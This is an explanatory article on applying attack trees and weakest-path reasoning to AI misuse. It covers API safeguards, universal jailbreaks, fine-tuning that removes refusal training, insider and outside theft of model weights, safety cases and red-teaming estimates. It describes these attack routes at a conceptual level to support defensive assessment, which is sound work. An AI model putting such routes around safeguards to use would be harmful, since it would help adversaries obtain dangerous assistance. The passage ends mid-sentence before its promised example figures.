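# Attack trees and weakest-path reasoning for AI misuse: combining claims about API safeguards and weight security

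## Two safety claims about one model

Attack trees and weakest-path analysis are methods from security engineering. An analyst lists the ways an adversary could reach a goal, judges how hard each one is, and looks for the easiest. In AI safety, the adversary's goal is harmful use of a powerful model, such as getting its help with a biological weapon. A developer that calls such a model safe to deploy relies on at least two claims, that users cannot get harmful help through the developer's own interface and that nobody can steal the model and run it somewhere else. Researchers mostly study these claims separately. An analyst can use attack trees to combine them and assess which adversaries the developer has kept out.

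### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and notes that the weights of such models can take up terabytes. But weights are still data, so anyone who copies them has the model.

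Most users never access the weights directly, but send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They do this in a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Since every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can add safeguards around the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check each input and output and block the harmful ones. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. The developer also pays people who report vulnerabilities in the safeguards, and fixes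 those vulnerabilities within a day. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, while most of the other safeguards consist of software and staff outside the weights.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets past these safeguards. The dangerous kind is the universal jailbreak, which an adversary can reuse throughout a long project instead of finding a new jailbreak for each question. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic procedure that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. In looser usage, the term covers a method that works for most harmful questions in a domain.

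Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. Companies use it to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting, or to a language poorly covered in the original training. Some developers sell it as a service: the customer supplies examples, and the developer trains an adapted version without handing over the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of access as a separate level between ordinary API use and weights that anyone can download. Fine-tuning matters for safety because it can train a model to stop refusing requests as well as to refuse them.

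An insider is a person with legitimate access to the developer's organisation or systems. Definitions differ on how much access counts, and a security promise can cover much less if the developer chooses a convenient definition.

Someone who holds the weights can disable the safeguards. The classifiers, identity checks and bans run on the developer's servers, so they are absent when someone runs the model on other hardware. Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that monitoring of the API "no longer matters because you're running it independently". Refusal training does travel with the weights, but fine-tuning removes it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200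 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Developers have tried to make models resist such tampering, but fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred examples can reverse those techniques too, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Running the stolen model is not much of an obstacle either. RAND names only two further requirements, computing power and the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit). Computing power had an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

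However, a thief can remove a model's refusals more easily than add knowledge the model never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an experiment in which filtering biohazard-related text out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than defences added after training did. OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its downloadable gpt-oss models stayed below its high capability thresholds. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering may also remove useful abilities. Filtering also doesn't help a developer whose model already has the dangerous knowledge, who still needs to claim both that the API safeguards work and that the weights are secure.

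### Two claims and four routes

The division of misuse into two kinds comes out clearly in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post of August 2025. A person can use a model through the API, where the developer controls the weights and can apply safeguards, or can use the weights directly, because the developer published them or somebody stole them. Preventing misuse therefore takes two achievements:

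- The API claim: adversaries who reach the model through the developer's interface cannot get harmful help from it.
- The weight-security claim: adversaries cannot obtain the weights.

Neither claim implies the other, and either can be true while misuse remains easy. If the classifiers are excellent but the weights are on a badly protected server, a thief can take the weights and run the model without the classifiers. And however well the weights are guarded, anyone with an account can get the harmful help without stealing them if a universal jailbreak is circulating on a public forum.

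The developer can also do more after a jailbreak than after a weight leak. It can respond to a jailbreak by retraining its classifiers, banning accounts or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model, and a fix on its servers reaches every user at once. None of these measures works on a leaked copy. Hosting platforms can delete the files, which will stop many casual users, but motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. The two failures could therefore be equally likely and still differ in expected harm.

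Adversaries have four main routes to misuse. In a jailbreak, an API user writes prompts that defeat the safeguards, while the model stays on the developer's servers. With fine-tuning access, a customer uses the developer's own training service to train the model to stop refusing. An insider can abuse legitimate access to copy the weights or help someone else copy them. In outside theft, an attacker without legitimate access steals the weights over the network, through a supplier or by physically breaking in.

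Fine-tuning access is the hardest route to place in the division between API safeguards and weight security. Zhan and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites, removed the safety training of a closed model through its fine-tuning API. The weights stayed with the developer, and the attack did not need a clever prompt. A developer that had tested its safeguards only against prompts could have correctly reported that they held and that its weights were secure, while a paying customer was removing the refusals. Fine-tuning belongs under the API claim, but an API claim based only on prompt testing does not cover it.

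RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, extortion and armed break-in. It concludes that strong security against one category does not protect an organisation from the others. It is harder to establish how often theft succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, writing in 2024, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, and referred to press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These findings are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft, but the distinction matters little for weight security because copies are outside the developer's control either way. The absence of confirmed thefts is also limited evidence that none has occurred,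 because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Much of the literature covers only one of the two claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing misuse safeguards and excludes measures against model theft. RAND covers theft and excludes misuse of legitimate APIs. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that developers apply to an API. These limits are sensible for specialists, but a good result under any one of them leaves the other claim untested.

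### The safety case

A developer can lay out its whole reasoning in a safety case, a type of document long used in nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in one illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least a thousand deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments and the evidence are meant to show that the system meets the objectives, and a reviewer should presume that it is unsafe until they do. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can access the model and how. Buhl and colleagues concede that critics accuse safety cases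 of giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. If that is right, the developer needs neither the API claim nor the weight-security claim, because a stolen copy would be as harmless as the hosted one. In a control case, the developer accepts that the capability exists and argues that particular measures stop threat actors from using it, so the case depends on both claims.

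A writer can overlook weight security when setting the scope of a safety case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a model "accessible via an API to anyone with a free online account". This is an ordinary scope, but an argument about safeguards within it holds only as long as nobody gets the model some other way. The case therefore assumes that the weights are secure, even if its writer doesn't say so.

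### Secure from whom?

In *Attack Trees*, which set out the method for a general audience of programmers, Bruce Schneier (1999) began by complaining that companies advertise products as "hacker proof". He argued that the word "security" has no meaning without answers to questions such as "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Attackers differ in skill, access, money and aversion to risk. A defender worried about organised crime must consider expensive attacks and people who will risk prison, while one worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail.

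An adversary class is a group of possible attackers described in these terms. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around one class, the novice, defined as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant domain and less than $30,000 to spend. RAND uses five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each class has all the abilities of the ones below it, and the top class covers highly resourced state operations. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The AI Security Institute likewise recommends that developers state which threat actors they have in mind when they set requirements for their safeguards.

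If a claim such as "the weights are secure" doesn't name a class of attacker, it can be true of the graduate student and false of an intelligence service. Naming a class for each claim helps little if the classes don't match. Suppose a developer shows that its API safeguards defeat novices and that its data centre withstands criminal hackers. This doesn't show that it has kept out a trained biologist with a modest budget and no interest in hacking, because the API evidence covers only less skilled people and the data-centre evidence covers an attack the biologist would never try.

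A single scale of attackers can mislead here too. RAND acknowledges that its scale simplifies, and the third class, OC3, includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. A disgruntled employee may have no money or hacking skill but still have a working login, which the others lack.

Suppose a developer hires experts to attack its classifiers, and after weeks of work they find no universal jailbreak. But one employee can copy the model's weights to a private drive without anyone else's approval. What can the developer truthfully claim about the model's safety?

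The company can claim that skilled people with only API access failed to find a universal jailbreak in a few weeks, which is useful to know. To claim that extremist groups cannot get the model's help, it would also need reasons to believe that no such group could bribe or threaten the employee, trick them out of a password, or get one of its own people hired into the job. All of these attacks appear on RAND's list. AI Lab Watch goes further and argues that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, since plenty of outsiders can hack an insider.

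A safety claim limited to novices might still hold. A lone person with $30,000 may not know who the employee is or have any way to approach them, in which case the weak storage does not help that person until someone else copies the weights and passes them on. The value of further work also depends on the adversary. Against a group that can reach the employee, another month of expert jailbreaking would not strengthen the developer's claim, but requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights might.

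## How attack trees and path analysis work

### Schneier's safe

An attack tree starts from something an attacker wants and breaks it down into ways of getting it. Schneier explains the method with a burglar and a safe. The goal of opening the safe is the root of the tree, and every item below it is a node. The main part of his tree looks like this:

- Open the safe
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
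  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop on the owner
        - Listen to a conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination during it

Most of the items are alternatives. The burglar can pick the lock or cut the safe open, so the root is an OR node, meaning that any one of the steps below it achieves the goal. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which requires all of its steps, because the burglar can't learn the combination by listening unless the owner mentions it. The leaves are the items at the ends of the branches, which the analyst does not break down further.

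The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the burglar has two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Since bribery is possible, the burglar can get the combination from the owner, which makes it possible to learn the combination and therefore to open the safe. The same rule works for other yes-or-no properties, such as whether an attack is legal.

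Costs are more informative. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because an attacker who can choose has no reason to pay more. An AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner may decide to ignore attacks that cost more.

The analyst can also combine properties, for example by looking for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. In Schneier's example, this is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the defender pays that person more, which raises the cost of the bribe to $80,000. The value of the root rises only to $60,000, because the cheapest attack is then a different one, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to threaten the person.

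So the defender made bribery $60,000 more expensive, but the safe only $40,000 more expensive to open. Raising the price of the bribe to a million dollars would not increase the cost of opening the safe any further unless the defender also guarded against the thugs. In general, strengthening one branch of an OR node helps only until that branch costs as much as the next cheapest one.

Adding a step that every attack requires is more useful. If the owner moved the safe into a locked room that cost $15,000 to enter, the analyst would put an AND node above the whole tree, and every attack would cost $15,000 more.

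### Encryption keys and easier attacks

Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys, since longer keys are harder to break. But an attacker who wants to read someone's email can instead record the victim's keystrokes, photograph the screen with a hidden camera, guess the passphrase that protects the key, or modify the copy of PGP on the victim's hard drive. All of these are much easier than breaking the encryption. Schneier compares relying on a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping that the enemy runs into it. In the attack tree, a longer key makes an already difficult branch more difficult, but it doesn't make the root goal, reading the email, any harder to achieve.

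He recommends taking several months to build a tree if necessary. The analyst chooses a goal, thinks of every attack that could achieve it, and then does the same with each attack as the goal. Someone else then looks for attacks the analyst missed. The finished tree also reveals unwritten assumptions, such as that nobody can bribe the programmers who write PGP. The analyst has to research the leaf values separately and keep them up to date, because attacks become easier over time.

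A finished tree can become a branch of a larger one. An analyst whose system includes PGP needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree and doesn't have to understand the cryptography. This is convenient when different specialists assess different parts of a system, but it can give wrong answers when the parts share a step.

### Attacks as sets of steps

Schneier described his method informally. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines trees mathematically and shows when the upward calculation gives the right answer. It treats an attack as a collection of steps the attacker must carry out, and a tree as a set of such attacks. A leaf stands for one attack with one step. An OR node stands for all of its children's attacks. An AND node stands for every attack that can be made by combining one attack from each child.

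One example is a tree for getting a free lunch. One branch requires the attacker to order a meal and leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. This branch contains two attacks, "order, window" and "order, run", and the whole tree contains six. Two trees that look different but contain the same attacks are equivalent, so an analyst can rearrange a tree to make it easier to read without changing its meaning.

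This definition leaves out the order of the steps. Where order matters, later authors add a "sequential AND" node, whose steps the attacker must complete from left to right. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), some of the literature treats leaves as actions and some treats them as subgoals. This difference can affect the numbers, since trying to bribe an employee (an action) may have a very different cost from having an employee who has accepted a bribe (a subgoal).

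Every measure needs two operations, one for OR nodes and one for AND nodes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the pairs for the common ones:

| Measure | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
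| Lowest skill required | minimum | maximum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | maximum | product |
| Greatest damage | maximum | sum |

An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, so adding an easy step makes the attack more expensive but doesn't keep out anyone who could already carry out the other steps.

In principle, the analyst finds the cost of a tree by listing all its attacks, adding up the steps in each and taking the smallest total:

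cost of tree = minimum over all attacks of (sum of the costs of the steps in that attack)

Listing every attack soon becomes impractical because the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The upward calculation visits each node only once. Mauw and Oostdijk show that the two methods agree if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. This holds for cost because a + min(b, c) always equals min(a + b, a + c).

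For some measures that look sensible, working up the tree and working through the list of attacks give different answers. Suppose an attacker needs step x and either step y or step z, and the defender can block x for $5, y for $3 and z for $4. Working up the tree, the defender compares blocking x for $5 with blocking both y and z for $7, and chooses x. Working through the list, the defender blocks y to stop the attack "x, y" and z to stop "x, z", for a total of $7. Blocking x is better here because it stops both attacks. A defender who buys the cheapest fix for each attack on a list can therefore overspend.

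### Two kinds of probability

Probability needs more care than cost because analysts use the word for two different quantities. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can steal the notebook in which the owner wrote it, with a 7% chance of success, or intercept transactions (95%) and then break weak encryption (1%). The second attack has a 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 chance of success, or just under 1%, so stealing the notebook is the attack most likely to succeed.

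That is the right figure for a thief who tries only the best option. If thieves try both, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ = 0.07 + 0.0095 − 0.0007 ≈ 0.079

The gap is small here but grows with the number of routes. If ten independent routes each have a 7% chance of success, the weakest path still has a 7% chance, but the probability that at least one route succeeds is about 52%. An analyst who reports only the weakest path can therefore understate the risk from many attackers, or from one who can keep trying.

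Both calculations also assume that the steps are independent. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of opening each of two locks, multiplying gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of opening both. But if the same stolen key opens both locks, the chance is still one in ten. Wrongly assuming independence usually makes a system with several layers of protection look safer than it is.

### When one step serves two branches

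Cost calculations go wrong in a similar way when an attacker can use the same step twice. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door to get into an office. The tree's three leaves are distracting the guard at the turnstile for $30, sneaking through the door behind an employee for $80, and forging a badge for $100. The badge works at both the turnstile and the door.

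The upward calculation takes the cheapest option at each barrier:

min($30, $100) + min($100, $80) = $110

But the intruder can forge one badge for $100 and use it at both barriers. The calculation misses this attack because the badge is the more expensive option at each barrier considered separately, and is cheapest only when used at both.

Either answer can be right. If the intruder needed a fresh badge at each barrier, $110 would be correct. Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately count repeated steps by treating an attack as a multiset, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. The tree alone doesn't show which reading fits the real system, so the analyst has to decide.

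In another three-leaf example, from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the error is much larger. The attacker needs a or b, and also b or c, where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The upward calculation counts b twice and gives a cost of 4, but the attacker only has to do b once, for 2. When one effort really does serve both branches, this double counting can only err in favour of the defender's claim. It can make an attack look more expensive than it is, and it can make the most likely attack look less probable, because counting the same 50% step twice turns it into 25%.

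No simple correction exists for large trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no choices in which no path repeats a step. This works well in practice, although the diagram can become exponentially large in the worst case.

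Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg show what information the ordinary calculation discards. For the office, they keep the lowest cost of getting past neither barrier ($0), the turnstile alone ($30), the door alone ($80) and both ($100). The analyst can get the correct answer from these four numbers, but not from the two separate minimums, $30 and $80, alone. A specialist who reports a single number for each part of a system can lose the same information.

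The simple upward calculation still gives the correct minimum skill level when branches share steps, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove. Counting a step twice doesn't change a maximum, so forging a badge takes the same skill whether the intruder uses it once or twice. An analyst who only wants to know which attackers are skilled enough can therefore use this calculation, provided that skill forms a single scale.

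### Attackers who act only when it pays

An attacker may think about more than cost. A cheap attack can be unattractive if it will probably fail or end in prison. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, therefore give each leaf several values: its cost, its probability of success (p), and the penalties the attacker can expect after succeeding or failing. The attacker's expected profit is

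−cost + p × (gain − expected penalty after success) − (1 − p) × expected penalty after failure

In one of their examples, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $150,000. If the attacker never got caught, the average profit would be $1,000. Expected penalties of $2,000 after success and $1,000 after failure turn that into an average loss of $100, so a rational attacker would not attempt the attack.

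Buldas and colleagues also analyse a software company whose competitor wants to steal its code and release the product first. They based this on a real company but changed the numbers. The competitor would gain $6 million if the whole plan succeeded. It can get the code in three ways. It can expect to lose $561,000 by bribing a programmer, make about $4,000 from a network attack, or make almost $2.5 million from a burglary, so it chooses burglary. After accounting for the cost of turning the code into a product and the risk of getting caught using it, the whole plan has an expected profit of $319,000.

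The company can buy one of two security packages. The first costs $1 million and doubles the burglar's chance of getting caught, which leaves the competitor with an expected profit of $219,000. The second costs $2 million and halves the chance that the burglary succeeds, which turns the profit into an expected loss of $896,000. The company should buy the more expensive package, because the competitor would still expect to profit from the burglary if it bought the cheaper one.

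This approach lets a defender make the weaker but more realistic claim that burglary is unprofitable rather than impossible. However, the claim covers only attackers who want money. Buldas and colleagues say that their model fits terrorism badly, and terrorism is one of the main concerns in the misuse of powerful AI models.

The calculation can also miss the most profitable complete attack, because at each OR node it keeps only the option that looks most profitable there. To be certain of finding that attack, the analyst would have to check every combination of options, and a tree with 20 two-way OR nodes has more than a million. Buldas and colleagues also assume that the steps under an AND node are independent, which they acknowledge may be false.

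### Trees that include defences

An ordinary attack tree has no nodes for defences, so the analyst represents a defence by changing a leaf value, as with the bribe, or by adding a step for the attacker, as with the locked room. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives defences their own nodes and costs. A defence disables an attack, and another attack may disable the defence. In the paper's example of stolen user data, regular software updates block two ways of obtaining a password, but an attacker who hijacks the system that translates internet addresses can stop the updates.

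They then calculate how expensive the defender can make an attack with each possible budget. The result is a Pareto front, a list of the combinations in which the defender cannot raise the cost of attack any further without spending more. Copae and colleagues calculate one for the theft of money from a bank account, using arbitrary units of cost:

| Spent on defence | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|
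| 0 | 90, at a cash machine |
| 30, to cover the keypad | 150, through online banking |
| 50, to add text-message authentication | 165, at a cash machine with a hidden camera |

The thief switches between the cash machine and online banking as the defender closes whichever option is cheaper. Stronger passwords are also available to the defender, but none of the best combinations of defences includes them. Copae and colleagues assumed this switching and did not observe it in real thieves. In the model, the thief sees all the defences and always chooses the cheapest attack left.

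These figures also assume that the thief needs two phishing attacks, one for the username and one for the password. If a single attack gets both, the cheapest theft costs 80 with no defences, 90 when the defender spends 20, and 140 when the defender spends 50. The first worthwhile purchase then costs 20 instead of 30. Counting a shared step once instead of twice can therefore change which defence a company should buy first and how safe it believes it is.

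### What computers can and cannot settle

Computing power is rarely the main obstacle. Copae and colleagues tested their methods on randomly generated trees with up to 325 nodes, because organisations seldom publish large trees of their own, to protect confidentiality. Analysing the largest trees took about a thousandth of a second when they had no shared steps and about a thousand seconds when they did. Trying every combination could take close to three hours for trees of fewer than 50 nodes.

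Good leaf values are harder to get. *QuADTool* (2024) describes software that accepts an estimate and a margin of error for each leaf and carries the uncertainty up the tree with little extra computation. Suppose a bribe costs between $10,000 and $90,000, and the cheapest alternative attack costs $60,000. The root's value is then between $10,000 and $60,000. Reporting only the midpoint of the bribe's range, $50,000, would hide the possibility that the attack costs as little as $10,000.

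Recent work automates more of the construction but still depends on human estimates. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a defender has noticed an intruder but doesn't know what the intruder wants. Its program works out which places the intruder could have reached since the last sighting, ranks the likely targets, and builds a tree for them. None of the test scenarios included measured costs, so the researchers assigned the costs, travel times and target values themselves. They tried 66 different weightings to check how much these choices mattered. In a single building, the program identified the target consistently when a target's strategic value made up at least 20% of its score. In an industrial complex with several buildings, the threshold was 50%. The results were also sensitive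 to changes in the strategic values themselves.

Another system, *ThreatForest* (2026), uses several software agents to write attack trees for an application. Its evaluation includes scores for how many kinds of attack the trees cover and whether the threats contain fabricated content. Coverage matters more for a safety claim because a missing attack can leave the true weakest path out of the calculation. An invented attack wastes the defender's time or, if it looks easy, makes the system seem weaker than it is.

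### Path analysis at nuclear sites

Engineers who protect nuclear material developed a related method long before Schneier's article. In 1977 Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a way to estimate whether guards would stop an intruder in time. He designed it to run on a hand-held programmable calculator.

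The engineers first decide which attackers to plan for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the description of these attackers the design basis threat, and treats it as the basis for designing a site's protection. It might specify how many attackers there are, what weapons and tools they carry, and whether an employee helps them. The concept entered the IAEA's international recommendations in a revision completed in 1999, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. By defining the threat, designers answer Schneier's question "Secure from whom?" before they build anything. If six armed attackers arrive at a site whose designers planned for three, the original assessment is of little use in predicting what will happen.

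Next the engineers map every path to the target. Each path has barriers that delay the attackers and sensors that may detect them. Detection is useful only if the remaining barriers delay the attackers long enough for the guards to arrive. The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards arrive before the attackers finish. The engineers multiply this by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the guards stop the attackers once they have intercepted them.

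Suppose guards need five minutes to respond. Attackers climb a fence, spend one minute crossing open ground, two minutes breaking through a door, three minutes opening a vault and one minute removing the material. The fence sensor has a 50% chance of detecting them, the door sensor 80% and the vault sensor 90%. An alarm at the fence leaves seven minutes and one at the door leaves six, so the guards arrive in time. An alarm at the vault leaves only four minutes, which is too late. If the sensors are independent and the alarms always reach the guards, the probability of interruption is

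1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9

The site's best sensor contributes nothing to this figure. To make it useful, the engineers would have to add at least a minute of delay after it or shorten the guards' response time.

Suppose the building also has a roof hatch that takes as long to break through as the door but has no sensor. On this path only the fence sensor can raise the alarm in time, so the probability of interruption is 0.5. The engineers judge the whole site by this path because it is the most vulnerable. If the guards win 80% of confrontations, the site's effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A better sensor on the door would not raise this figure, because attackers who know about the hatch would use it.

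Engineers try to avoid this situation through balanced protection, which means protecting every path about equally well. A sensor on the hatch as good as the one on the door would bring both paths to 0.9. Balance alone isn't enough, since removing the door sensor would also balance the site, at 0.5. Engineers therefore combine balance with defence in depth, which makes attackers overcome several layers on each path. In an attack tree, depth adds steps to an AND node, while balance keeps one child of an OR node from being much easier than the others.

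The analysis still depends on finding the right paths. The original method evaluates one path at a time. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* recommends checking every path at a simple site and using a broader computer model at a complex one, so that engineers don't overlook a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk, 2023) extended the method to many paths by simulating attacks with random variation.

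Some attackers don't follow a path from the fence to the vault. An employee with a badge can pass several barriers without breaking through them or setting off an alarm. A Sandia training text, *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), therefore lists insider analysis and path analysis as separate tasks.

Sandia (2005) reported that earlier methods assessed cyber and physical security separately, and so did not model an attacker who uses both, for example by having hackers disable a sensor before a break-in. At the site described above, hackers who switched off the fence sensor would reduce the probability of interruption on the hatch path from 0.5 to zero. Neither a physical assessment that assumed working sensors nor a computer assessment that ignored what the sensor was guarding would reveal this.

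## Routes through the API: jailbreaks, fine-tuning access and exempted accounts

Anyone with an account can attack a model through its API, so a developer can find out how hard this is by paying people to try. The results supply leaf values for the API part of an attack tree, which might look like this:

- Get harmful help through the API
  - Defeat the safeguards with a jailbreak
    - Find a new jailbreak
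    - Use one that somebody has published
    - Buy one that somebody is keeping secret
  - Train the model to stop refusing, through the developer's fine-tuning service
  - Use an account that the developer has exempted from some safeguards
    - Get an exemption by deceiving the developer
    - Steal or misuse an exempted customer's access
  - Ask only questions that look harmless

Every node above the leaves is an OR node. Apart from fine-tuning, the branches come from a list of threats in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). An adversary can also collect the model's answers through the API and train a copy on them, but this gives them a separate model, so it belongs with theft.

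### From red-teaming to a leaf value

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. A typical result is that testers found two jailbreaks in a month, but the developer can't tell from this how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues describe a way to estimate that harm from red-teaming results. Their adversary is a novice with less than $30,000, and they count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

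Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask during such a project. Red team members then try to get the model to fulfil them. They can reword or split up requests, take them in any order and combine parts of several answers. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results are then plotted as a curve showing how the number of requests fulfilled rises with the time spent evading safeguards.

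A curve of answers obtained against hours spent gives more information than a single time. Suppose one tester spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets an answer every few minutes, while another needs four hours for every request. Both have about ten answers after about 40 hours. To reach 20 answers, the first tester needs about another hour and the second needs another 40.

The developer tests account bans separately. If it banned testers whenever it caught them, they would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them keep their accounts and adds the time needed to replace each one. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for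 methods that would be illegal to test. If a tester fulfils 20 requests in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts, and replacing an account takes five hours, the adjusted time is 50 hours.

In the hypothetical deployment, the developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours by retraining them on newly discovered jailbreaks. The experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a patch might arrive before the novice has asked much. A tester with the same jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon. To account for this difference, the developer patches the test system after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

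The measured times are useful only if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them a bonus for getting past the safeguards, choosing people who own no shares in the developer, and dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. The testers should also have every resource a novice could have, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. They do have one advantage, because they can submit answers for grading until one passes, while a real novice may not discover that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails.

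All this is meant to make the testers faster than a novice, so that their times are a lower bound on the novice's. The bound doesn't hold for adversaries who are better than the testers. If the testers take 50 hours, a well-funded group with its own jailbreaking experts might take 10.

Finally, the developer combines the curves into one distribution and extrapolates it. Under weakest-path reasoning, the fastest tester deserves special attention, because once one person publishes a jailbreak, everyone can use it. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by continuing the tests after release and letting the red team search the internet for jailbreaks. If somebody posts one that works, the measured time should fall for every tester.

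### The uplift model

Whether 50 hours is enough to prevent misuse depends on how much the model helps and how long people are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an uplift model. Experts estimate:

- a, the number of misuse attempts per year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people spend on an attempt
- p_none(t), the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds without the AI assistant
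- p_pre(t), the same probability with an assistant that has no safeguards
- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to that assistant

The safeguard evaluation supplies E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. From these figures the developer calculates p_post(t), the probability of success with the safeguarded assistant. The expected damage per year without the assistant, the expected damage with it, and the difference between them are:

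R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The integrals average the chance of success over attempts of different lengths. A fourth equation connects them to the red-teaming results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) days longer. Under the equation, the novice has the same chance of success at the end in both cases. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day and needs 30 extra days in total to evade the safeguards for 90 requests. The novice has the same chance of success after 60 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them. On a graph of success against time, safeguards move each point on the curve right by E(r) days.

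In attack-tree terms, evading the safeguards is an extra step under an AND node, and its time is added to the rest of the project. The following invented figures show how the calculation works:

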